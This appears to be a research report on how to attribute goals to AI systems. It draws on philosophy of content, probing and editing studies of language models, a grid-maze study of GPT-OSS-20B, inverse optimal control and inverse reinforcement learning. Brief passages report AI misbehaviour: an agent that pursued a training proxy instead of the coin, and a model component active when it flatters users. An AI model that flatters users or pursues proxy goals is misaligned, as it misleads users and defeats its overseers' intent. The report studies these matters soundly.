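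Chalmers finds two principles behind most philosophical theories of how internal states get their content. The first, *information*, is that a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions. The second, *use*, is that a state represents whatever it directs the system's further processing and behaviour towards. The usual account of desire follows the second principle. Roughly, a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers reports a widely held view that neither principle is enough alone, and that theories increasingly combine them.

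For example, how the robot mouse uses its counter doesn't by itself determine whether it is after the cheese, because the opposite goal, with the opposite belief about whiffs, fits its turns equally well. But if the count tends to be high when the cheese is on the right, then by the information principle a high count represents cheese on the right, so a mouse that turns right when the count is high is after the cheese. This settles the question only if everyone agrees on which conditions are suitable, because in a room where somebody pipes the smell to the wrong side, a high count goes with cheese on the left.

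Together, these ideas give a fairly definite account of having a goal. The system has one state that represents an outcome, and others that represent its situation and what its actions would do. The first state causes actions through the others, so the same goal leads to different actions in different situations. Researchers could test whether they have found such a state by changing it and leaving everything else alone. The system should then start to act in ways that suit the new outcome. If its behaviour stays the same or becomes disorganised, the state probably does not represent the system's goal.

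If a goal is an internal state that directs behaviour, a thermostat has one, because turning the dial changes its setting and the heater then works towards the new temperature. Chalmers accepts that a thermostat has a goal in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sets a higher standard, under which a goal must unite cases that no single mechanism unites. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different stimuli, and a physiologist would find no single mechanism common to all these cases and absent from everything else the animal does. The goal of getting food unites them. A thermostat doesn't meet this standard, because one simple mechanism explains all its switching.

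Researchers have carried out the experiment successfully for something like a belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%. That alone proves little, because a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves from the model's activity and compute the board from them. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activity to represent a different board, and the model then chose moves that suited the edited board.

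Doing the same for a goal is harder. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, and for Othello they get the labels by looking at the board. Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious where the labels for goals would come from unless one already knew the system's goals. Other methods need no labels, but it can be unclear whether what they find is a goal. One such method found a component of the model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers observes that a system can flatter people without having any concept of flattery, so this component may reflect a habit rather than a goal.

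### Goals from selection and training

In the historical version, a system's goal is the effect that explains why evolution or learning preserved its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein trace this approach to Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, who developed it mainly for representations. For Millikan, what a mental state represents depends on the function of the system that produces it, and a function is an effect that explains why natural selection favoured the thing that has it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function. For Dretske, what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of a period of learning.

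This explains how a system can have a goal it never achieves. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping, and a toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake, because toads snap at such things to catch prey. It also specifies the conditions that the information principle left open. If the mouse learned to use its counter in rooms where whiffs came from the side with the cheese, a high count means cheese on the right, and it still means this in the room with the piped smell.

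A drawback of the historical view is that two identical machines can have different goals. In a footnote, Block mentions a copy of his talking machine created by a cosmic accident. He considers it exactly as unintelligent as the original, because he cares about how simple the processing is, not where it came from. Suppose an accident instead produced a copy of the robot with the planner. On the historical view, the copy would have no goal, even though it would cross the floor to the cheese every time, for the same physical reasons as the original. This is difficult to accept if goals are supposed to explain what a system does now.

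The history of a trained network is at least well documented. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a selection process of the required kind, because it keeps the settings that reduce the network's errors, much as natural selection keeps the traits that help an organism survive. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts a network toward fewer errors, but they don't think this difference matters.

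Even with complete records, it can be unclear what training selected for. One agent was rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent kept running to the right. Every training run that reached the coin had also reached the right-hand end, so training strengthened both tendencies equally. The toad raises the same problem. The philosopher Karen Neander says its visual states represent small, dark, moving objects, but one could also say they represent flies, since catching flies is what made them useful.

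The agent's goal can be defined as the coin because the coin triggered the reward. This makes the goal definite but a poor guide to what the agent will do. To predict where the agent will run next, one must find out what it learned, and the training record is only partial evidence of that.

Conversely, a network can learn something that nobody trained it to do. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots" because their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next word. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help with this, since a model that has learned some physics will better predict the next word of a physics textbook. By the same reasoning, a network might acquire goals it was never directly rewarded for, if pursuing them helped it earn the reward.

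Researchers have also looked for traces of training in a network's internal activity. In an early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposed a definition of goal-directedness that is easier to compute than earlier ones, and found that it correlated with features associated with seeking power in small Markov decision processes. Xu and Rivera then tested whether a classifier could tell from a language model's activity if the model had been trained on a sparse objective, which scores only a few outcomes, or a dense one, which gives feedback almost everywhere. When they trained the classifier on one dataset and the model on another, the classifier became better at detecting the dense objective as the model's training progressed. They describe the results as inconclusive. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify how a model was trained,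 and in the coin example, knowing that did not predict where the agent would go.

### Whether language models want anything

Goldstein and Levinstein apply both Dennett's approach and the representational one to chatbots. They find strong evidence that language models represent things. A desire also requires a stable disposition to act, and they consider it an open question whether language models have one.

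On Dennett's approach, the evidence that a system has goals comes from behaviour that looks like pursuing an end by different means. In a game where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, an early version of ChatGPT offered more after playing the other role. More impressively, agents that write software break a task into parts, write code, run tests, and change their approach when a test fails.

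However, a user's instructions set the agent's goal, and many agents begin each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to regard the model as using many means to one end.

They suggest two answers. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, one with the goal of winning at chess and another with the goal of writing a poem. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all of the different behaviour. The first answer fits how people use chatbots, but each goal would last only as long as its conversation, so learning what a model wanted in one would tell us little about the next. Knowing a single underlying goal would tell us much more, but almost any reply might please somebody, so the second answer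 needs a definition of pleasing the user that rules out some of the things a chatbot might do.

Goldstein and Levinstein expect looking inside to make the question easier, because researchers have complete access to a language model's internals but nothing comparable for a human brain. Chalmers describes a program they might build with this access, which would list a system's attitudes as they arise. In a game of chess, the list might show the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Many models already write out similar lists when they reason before answering, but Chalmers cites evidence that this written reasoning is often an inaccurate account of why a model gave its answer.

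### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked it to move to a goal square on a grid by the shortest route, one step at a time. Before every step the model received the whole grid as text, so it didn't need to remember or explore anything. The grids had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and six densities of obstacles, from an open floor to a maze without loops. The model attempted ten grids for each combination of size and density, ten times each, for a total of 3,000 runs.

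The model usually made an optimal move, but the share of such moves fell as the grids got harder, from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% without obstacles to 66.6% in the full mazes. A model that fails in a big maze may be trying to reach the goal and getting lost, so these numbers depend as much on how well it can navigate as on what it is trying to do.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model relied on accidental features of the grids by mirroring them, rotating them by 90 degrees, transposing them, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any of their measures. This is evidence against a crude habit like that of the agent that always ran right, but its strength depends on the original grids. If the goal was to the left as often as to the right, mirroring would make a model with a bias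 to the right do worse on some grids and better on others, and these changes would cancel out in the averages.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched a key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, making the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 97% of all moves were optimal, but 75% of the non-optimal ones took the model towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected this key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key.

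If the model had no preference between the paths, it should take the one with the key about 50% of the time. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took the same path when there was no key on it, so part of the preference may have been for the path itself. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length how keys work and stressed that the agent needs one to open a door.

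If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, the model had a weak second goal of collecting keys, because assuming that goal makes its moves easier to predict. If a goal is a state inside the system, it matters whether the model represented the key as something to get or whether the word merely disturbed its choice of moves. Arghal and colleagues examined the model's internal states, but in the grids without keys.

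They first trained probes to predict what was on each square from the model's activity. Before the model began to reason, their best probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on those grids. The probes located the goal and the agent to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids, but often missed walls. After the model had reasoned about its move, accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%.

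Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its internal activity. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activity therefore contained some information about moves several steps ahead, and the reasoning made the next move easier to predict.

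Arghal and colleagues treated the decoded picture of the grid as the model's beliefs and asked whether its wrong moves would have been right if that picture were true. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been. They conclude that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

Their other figures weaken this conclusion. If the model acts on the decoded picture, the picture should predict its moves better than the real grid does. On the smallest grids, roughly 1% of all moves were right only according to the picture, and 9% were right only according to the real grid. On the largest grids, the two shares were about equal, at 13% each. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing each blurred picture to one position each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the pictures accounted for more moves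 than the real grid did, but the extra positions also make more moves count as right. A comparison with pictures blurred at random would show how much of the agreement is luck.

These probes do not show that the model uses the information they found. Arghal and colleagues tested this by running the model on two grids where the agent or the goal stood in different places, so that different moves were best, and copying internal activity from one run into the other. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once always changed it, but that is close to giving the model the other grid or the other decision. Editing what the probes had found in the Othello model was enough to change its moves, but nobody has yet shown this for the grid model, and Arghal and colleagues leave the causal question open.

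Even a successful edit would have concerned the model's representation of the grid rather than its goal, because every run instructed the model to reach the goal square. A model instructed to avoid that square would also need to represent its location. To find the goal itself, researchers could run the model on the same grids with each instruction, identify the difference in its activity, and test whether swapping that difference makes the model switch between approaching and avoiding the square.

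## Cost functions as redescriptions of behaviour

Sceptics doubt that there is a goal either in a system's behaviour or inside the system. Calling behaviour optimal means claiming that it minimises some cost function. If almost any behaviour does so, finding such a function is no evidence that the system is trying to minimise it, and the function is only another way to write down the policy. McGregor and colleagues' theorem about deterministic systems supports the same conclusion, but its proof relies on invented environments such as "doom". Control theory offers a cleaner test, because the observer knows the dynamics and the costs are ordinary ones.

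### Kalman's test

Kalman asked in 1964 which cost functions make a given control law optimal, and for some control laws the answer is none. A small example shows why. Let x be a system's distance from its target and u the push it receives, this time in continuous time:

dx/dt = x + u

Without a push, the system drifts away from its target ever faster. The rule u = −kx turns the equation into dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so the distance shrinks to zero if k is greater than 1. A standard cost adds up qx² + ru² over all future time, where r is positive and q is at least zero. Solving Bellman's equation much as before gives

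q / r = k(k − 2)

A gain of k = 3 is therefore optimal for an agent that puts three times as much weight on squared error as on squared effort. A gain of 1.5 also brings the system to its target, but it would need q / r = −0.75. No standard cost fits this gain, because the negative ratio would mean rewarding the agent for being off target.

The totals for a system that starts at distance 1 show what is wrong with the lower gain:

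| Gain k | Total squared error | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A gain of 1.5 takes as much effort as a gain of 3 and produces four times the error. The lower gain saves no effort because the system keeps drifting while the control acts. A gain of 2 produces less error than 1.5 and takes less effort, so 1.5 can't be the best choice however error and effort are weighted.

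Kalman's general test uses a quantity called the *return difference*. Suppose that an engineer cuts the feedback loop at the point where the controller's push enters the system, and sends in a push that oscillates at frequency ω. The system responds, the controller reacts to the response, and another push arrives at the other side of the cut. The return difference is the push that went in minus the push that came back, as a multiple of the push that went in. In the example it is

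F(iω) = 1 + k / (iω − 1)

where i is the square root of −1 and keeps track of the delay between the two pushes. The size of F is given by

|F(iω)|² = (ω² + (k − 1)²) / (ω² + 1)

With k = 3, |F| is 2 for a constant push and falls towards 1 as the oscillation gets faster. With k = 1.5, it starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 without reaching it. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some standard quadratic cost if and only if |F| is at least 1 at every frequency. In the example, k must therefore be at least 2, which agrees with the formula for q / r.

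Engineers cared about the return difference, F, long before anyone connected it with optimality. Roughly, feedback divides the effect of variations in a system's components by F, so when F is below 1, feedback increases that effect. Kalman was pleased to find optimal control so closely linked to this older view of feedback.

The theorem also gives some support to a sceptic about goals, because an engineer can restate the claim that a control law is optimal for a standard quadratic cost as a fact about sensitivity, without mentioning a goal. But the theorem also shows that the claim has content, since it is false of the controller with a gain of 1.5.

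### A cost for every linear rule

That controller fails only because of what a standard cost may contain. Suppose instead that the cost at each moment is (u + 1.5x)². It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when u = −1.5x. The rule with a gain of 1.5 therefore has a total cost of zero, and nothing can beat that. Multiplied out, the cost is

u² + 3xu + 2.25x²

which contains the usual terms for effort and error, plus a *cross term* that multiplies the action by the state.

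Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that every linear control law in which the action depends only on the present state is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. If the cost may also depend on how quickly the action changes, the same is true of sufficiently smooth linear controllers that have a memory, such as one that adds up past errors. If an observer allows all these costs, describing such a linear controller as optimal adds no information about it.

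Engineers routinely use cross terms, so they can't be dismissed as a trick. MIT's *Interpreting LQR in the Frequency Domain* (2026), a lecture for a control course, includes one in its definition of the standard problem. Hespanha's *Linear Systems* derives the optimal control law for such costs by rearranging them so that the action appears only in a squared term, which is zero when u = −Kx. Cross terms can also have a physical meaning. Mechanical power is force times speed, so a cost on the work a muscle does multiplies an action by a state.

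Discounting is an even less suspicious way to rescue the gain of 1.5. If a cost at time t counts for only e^(−ρt) of its full amount, the formula becomes

q / r = k(k − 2 + ρ)

With ρ = 1, a gain of 1.5 is optimal for a weight ratio of 0.75, without any cross term. An observer who is free to choose the discount rate after measuring the gain can make any positive gain optimal. Even a gain of 0.5, which lets the system drift away for ever, can be optimal, because a sufficiently impatient agent gives little weight to where the system ends up. Discount rates are hard to measure independently, as the dispute over Zurcher's discount rate shows.

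In *Control Theory*, Mirkin tells students at the Technion that "every controller is optimal with respect to some cost function", but that not every optimal controller makes sense. He recommends optimisation as a tool for design and warns against treating it as the aim of control, because no cost function can reflect all of an engineer's requirements. This is a problem for anyone who would identify a controller's goal from its history. The records might show that an engineer computed the gain by minimising a certain cost, even though the engineer wanted an aircraft that pilots find easy to fly and chose whatever weights produced one.

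### Stating the costs in advance

A researcher can answer the sceptic by choosing the class of costs before looking at the behaviour. If the researcher predicts that a controller minimises squared error and squared effort, with no cross term and no discounting, a measured gain between 1 and 2 refutes the prediction. Similar tests exist for tasks that end at a fixed time. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) presents the first complete condition for whether a quadratic cost exists for these tasks.

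Passing such a test is only modest evidence, because the class may be broad and several costs in it may fit. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) shows when two different criteria lead to the same feedback law. In the one-dimensional example, the cost function is no shorter a description than the policy, because the observer measures one number, the gain, and converts it into another, the ratio of the weights.

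The two descriptions predict different behaviour when the dynamics change. Suppose the system starts to drift twice as fast, so that dx/dt = 2x + u. An agent that weights squared error three times as heavily as squared effort should raise its gain from 3 to about 4.65. The cost (u + 3x)², which explained the original behaviour equally well, is still lowest at a gain of 3. If the circuit fixes the gain, it will stay at 3, and attributing a concern for error and effort to the system will have led to a wrong prediction. If the gain rises to 4.65, a sceptic who regards the cost as a mere restatement of the old policy has to explain the change, since the old policy contained no information about the new gain.

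None of the available general rules for excluding costs like (u + 3x)² quite works here. MacDermott and colleagues exclude goals about the system's own actions, which rules out (u + 3x)² but also rules out effort, and effort is central to most theories of movement. In a footnote, they mention penalising complicated goals instead, but (u + 3x)² is fairly simple. For a muscle or a motor, the best reason to allow one cost and not another is probably independent knowledge of what the system's actions use up or wear out.

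### Just-so stories about the mind

Psychologists have had much the same argument, complicated by the need to model beliefs too. Many use Bayesian models, in which people make the best possible decisions with uncertain information. A person starts with a *prior*, how probable each hypothesis seemed beforehand, and updates it using the *likelihood*, how probable the new evidence is under each hypothesis. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, complained that researchers adjust the prior, the likelihood and the utility after seeing the data, which can make almost any behaviour look near-optimal.

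Bowers and Davis use the example of penalty kicks in football. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie found that goalkeepers make the most saves when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet they nearly always jump early. Kickers are most likely to score by aiming for an upper corner, but most of them shoot low. Bar-Eli and colleagues proposed that the players are optimising something other than saves or goals. A goalkeeper may feel worse about conceding a goal after standing still than after diving, and a kicker may find it more embarrassing to miss the net than to have the shot saved. Bowers and Davis find this reasonable as psychology, but they object that if the goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have called that optimal too, with saves as the utility.

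Priors can be adjusted to fit behaviour just as easily as cost functions can. Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why motorists speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained this illusion with a prior that most things move slowly, although they admitted they had no direct evidence for it. Other researchers then found that fast objects can seem to move even faster at low contrast. Stocker and Simoncelli noted that their model could fit this kind of result too, if the prior rose again at high speeds.

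In another case, researchers needed opposite assumptions for two similar tasks. People see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Many turn over the 2, which can't refute the rule, and few turn over the 7, which can. Oaksford and Chater showed that choosing the A and the 2 is nearly optimal if both symbols are rare and the person wants to learn as much as possible about how they are related. But their approach fitted 65 experiments in which people judged inferences from similar rules only if the symbols were assumed to be fairly common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people take a rule as a conjecture in the first task and as an assertion in the second. That may be true, but the mathematics of optimal choice doesn't predict it.

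Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, answered that optimal behaviour isn't defined until somebody specifies the problem, including what the person assumes about the world. A Bayesian model is then a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and an experiment can refute it. They said that the Bayesian framework as a whole can't be refuted, but that the same is true of its rivals and of the theory of evolution. Designers of neural network models also choose an architecture, a learning procedure and training examples, often with the data in mind, but Bayesian modellers at least have to state their choices.

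They also pointed out that researchers can measure a prior separately. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had asked students to predict, for instance, how long a man aged 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96 would live. They took the prior from real lifespan data, so they couldn't tune it to the answers. The students' predictions were often close to the best possible ones. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei then matched these results with a crude rule based on only two remembered cases. But the Bayesian model beat that rule in later experiments by Lewandowsky and colleagues.

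The study of lifespans is a good reply to the charge of flexibility, but it doesn't show that the students carried out a Bayesian calculation. Griffiths and colleagues don't think it has to. Exact calculations would be too slow for most real problems, and they compare their models to aerodynamics, which explains why wings work without describing a bird's muscles. They call this a teleological explanation, meaning that people may behave as they do because the behaviour solves the problem. This is more than a redescription because it is also a claim about history. A match between behaviour and an optimal solution explains the behaviour only if learning or natural selection favoured it for solving the problem.

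In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) argued that some other set of priors and likelihoods would probably fit the data just as well, so a successful model is weak evidence for its particular assumptions. They accepted, however, that the Bayesian approach should be judged by comparing it with alternatives to see which makes successful new predictions. By this point the two sides disagreed mostly about how often Bayesian models had done so. The explanation of penalty kicks could also be tested with a new prediction. If goalkeepers dive early to avoid looking idle, they should wait more often in training, when nobody is watching.

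### Whether goal-directedness is an objective property

Rajcic and Søgaard are similarly sceptical of attempts to measure how goal-directed a system is. They argue that a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures how well a formal model fits a system, not anything in the system itself. Most of their argument consists of problems they raise for the mouse example.

Rajcic and Søgaard begin with a mouse in a maze without cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. This would follow if goal-directedness meant optimality, but the score measures how well the goal predicts behaviour. An agent that expects the same reward from every action chooses at random, so the goal predicts behaviour no better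 than a random guess and the score is zero. In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues prove this, but object that zero is also the highest score possible in that maze, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards it.

They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the proof covers this case, because the mouse's choices affect what happens, though not how it ends. But even without the proof, the definition of the score gives zero for reaching the black hole if every choice earns the same reward, because the goal again predicts the mouse's choices no better than a guess.

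MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can depend on whether the observer distinguishes two outcomes or many. In the example, if falling in from the left and falling in from the right count as different outcomes, a mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for the goal of falling in from the left.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point about how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, to eat now or keep for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. They also ask whether a mouse with the goal of obtaining cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it. In a maze with one piece of cheese, many of these goals predict the same moves.

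A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows that the problem is worse than this. If a system's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. So if the mouse can relieve its hunger only by getting the cheese, it can never score higher for relieving its hunger than for getting the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a distant goal in what the system does in the near future. But the observer can't tell from the score alone whether the mouse wants the cheese itself or only needs it to relieve its hunger.

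Researchers can test many of the distinctions that the score can't make. They can swap one piece of cheese for another, offer mozzarella, or feed the mouse beforehand, and see whether it still runs. Some finer distinction will always remain untested, but people's goals aren't fully precise either. Somebody who wants a coffee may never have considered whether decaffeinated would do, and it would be odd to conclude that this person doesn't want coffee. Behaviour seldom supports a very precise description of a goal, which is a reason to attribute goals in rough terms.

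Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation adds a second mouse. Both mice can smell the cheese, and each can observe the other's decision while making its own. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and the methods for scoring a single agent no longer apply. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which depends on what the first expects the second to conclude. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become infeasible.

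The loop is less of a problem than it looks. Decisions made at the same moment can't influence each other, and if each mouse responds to the other's previous move, putting the moves in time order removes the loop. An observer who knows how the second mouse reacts can treat it as part of the first one's environment, along with the walls. If the second mouse tends to follow the first, walking away from the cheese may be a good way to get it, and the bluff will raise the first mouse's score. But the second mouse may change its habits once it has been fooled a few times, and a score based on its old habits is then a poor guide to what the first mouse will do next. The size of the calculation is also a problem, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that theirs may be infeasible in large environments even with one agent.

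Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals would identify its goal any better than observing its behaviour. They argue that the same goal can be implemented in very different ways, and that part of it may lie outside the system, as when a mouse finds cheese by searching for something yellow. To illustrate the first claim, they trained up to 1,000 small networks to sort points into two groups, each network on one of two sets of points. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which set it had learned, and these did no better than chance.

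This result is discouraging for attempts to read goals directly from weights, but it doesn't show that there was no fact about what each network's goal was. The networks had learned different tasks, and running them on a few points from each set would probably have distinguished most of them. Many different weights can produce the same behaviour, which is a good reason to study what a network does with its inputs. Sorting points is also a very limited example of a goal, since these networks never have to choose among means to an end.

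Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations, with other agents present, and record features such as persistence without first deciding what the systems want. They still accept the existing measures as useful tools if researchers state the assumptions behind them. The measures do seem to depend on such assumptions, but they can be more objective than Rajcic and Søgaard allow. Two researchers who agree on the maze, the possible outcomes and the goal will calculate the same score for the same mouse, whatever score either would prefer. Kalman's test also depends on a prior choice. Whether a gain of 1.5 is optimal depends on which costs are allowed, but two engineers who agree to exclude discounting and cross terms must both conclude that it isn't.

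## Whether the behaviour of a rational agent reveals its goal

Many reward functions fit an agent's policy perfectly, and some of them would lead to different behaviour in other circumstances. This is true even if the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the complete policy, including the probability of every action in every state, and even if the agent is perfectly optimal, or noisily rational with a known amount of noise. Researchers who fit cost functions to real behaviour also have to work with limited data and noisy measurements, and their assumption that the behaviour is close to optimal is doubtful.

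### Changes to the reward that leave the policy the same

Two of the ambiguities are harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change what a perfectly optimal agent does, but it changes what a noisily rational agent does unless the noise grows in proportion. An observer who knows the amount of noise can therefore also work out the scale of the rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change either agent's behaviour, provided that the agent can't affect the number of steps. (If it could end the task early, an extra point per step would be a reason to carry on.) Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same two ways, in the size of a degree and the position of zero, but there is still a fact about how warm a room is.

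The behaviour of a perfectly optimal agent also has a trivial interpretation, like the one McGregor and colleagues discussed, because any behaviour is optimal when the reward is zero everywhere. Noisy agents don't have this problem, because how often they choose each action shows how strongly they prefer it.

The ambiguity that causes trouble is *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. This works like a deposit on a bottle, except that the agent receives the money on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel:

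[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change, so the same actions remain best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits the idea to Ng and colleagues, who proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

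A shaped cost can look perfectly natural. Let x₁ be the distance of a cart from its target and x₂ its speed, and let a motor apply a push u:

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u

Suppose that the cart's controller minimises the total over all future time of

x₁² + 2x₂² + 2c·x₁x₂ + u²

With c = 0, the cost penalises distance, speed and effort, and the optimal policy is u = −x₁ − 2x₂. The same policy is optimal for every c between −√2 and √2, the range in which the cost can never be negative. A positive c raises the cost when the cart moves away from the target and lowers it when the cart moves closer. But x₂ is the rate of change of x₁, so 2c·x₁x₂ is the rate of change of c·x₁². On any route that ends at the target, this term adds up to −c times the square of the initial distance, so it does not affect which route is best.

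The cross terms in Kreindler and Jameson's theorem multiply the action by the state. This term contains no action, so a ban on goals about the system's own actions wouldn't exclude it.

*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) gives an exact condition for such alternatives to exist in discrete time. In the paper's example, a controller that minimises squared distance and squared effort is also optimal for a cost that includes speed. The extra terms equal a multiple of the change in squared distance from one step to the next, so they cancel when summed over successive steps. The condition also explains why a measured gain fixed the ratio of the two weights in this report's first example. That system had a single variable, which the control affected directly, so no potential could be added to its cost.

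The cart's costs all produce the same behaviour without discounting, but not when later costs count for less. Suppose that a cost incurred at time t is multiplied by e^(−t). With c = 1, the best policy is now about u = −0.66x₁ − 1.39x₂, and the cart still returns to the target. With c = −1, it is u = −x₂, so the cart brakes and stays wherever it stops. The cost with c = −1 includes a penalty for approaching the target, and with discounting this penalty exactly cancels the benefit of being closer, so reaching the target does not reduce the total cost.

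### All the rewards that fit a policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a formula for all the rewards that fit the policy of a noisily rational agent. If π(a | s) is the policy, the compatible rewards are

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ is the amount of noise (1/β in the earlier notation) and E is the average over the states that may come next. The function v gives every state a number, and the observer can choose these numbers freely.

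The first half of the proof combines two equations. For this kind of agent, λ log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the value of the action minus the value of the state, and Q(s, a) equals r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Eliminating Q gives the formula, with V in place of v. The second half shows that, for any v, an agent whose reward r is computed from the formula will have the policy π and will value the states at exactly v. The policy therefore contains no information about how much the agent values one state over another.

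Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown for each state.

If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is λ times the logarithm of its probability. An agent with this reward can ignore the future and still behave exactly as observed. This is the clearest example for the sceptic, because the reward only restates the policy, and every noisily rational agent has a reward of this kind that fits its behaviour. The agent's actual reward is also in the set, but the policy doesn't distinguish it from the others.

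The following example shows what is at stake. In state A, an agent can stay or go. If it goes, it enters state B and never leaves. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and suppose that the agent chooses each action half the time. Both of these rewards fit:

| | Keen agent | Indifferent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Going to B | −2.69 | −0.69 |
| Each step in B | 2 | 0 |

The keen agent likes being in B, where it earns 2 per step. This is worth 4 on arrival, and 2 after discounting by one step. But going costs it 2 more than staying does, which exactly cancels the attraction. The indifferent agent cares neither about B nor about the difference between the two actions. (The −0.69 is the logarithm of one half.)

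If the dynamics change so that staying also leads to B, the keen agent can reach B without incurring the extra cost, so it chooses "stay" 88% of the time. The indifferent agent still does so 50% of the time. An observer who had watched either agent in the original environment, for however long, would have had no basis for predicting which of these rates it would show.

This is consistent with the proof that shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics, because the keen agent's extra cost of 2 could be for entering B or for the effort of going. If it is for entering B, it also applies when staying leads to B, and the keen agent will then behave like the indifferent one. If it is for the effort of going, it applies only to going, and the two agents will behave differently. In the original environment the agent entered B exactly when it went, so its behaviour couldn't show which of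 the two the cost was for.

### What different kinds of rational agent reveal

Skalse and Abate worked out the ambiguity for the three models of behaviour that researchers use most. Besides shaping, they consider changes that move reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. If an action leads to a red or a green square with equal probability, a reward of 10 for red has the same effect on behaviour as a reward of 10 for green. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value without affecting behaviour.

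| Agent | Changes that leave the policy the same | What the policy reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | Shaping, and moving reward between results of an action | How all policies rank in that environment |
| Optimal, with a bonus for varied choices | The same | The same |
| Perfectly optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Only which policies are best |

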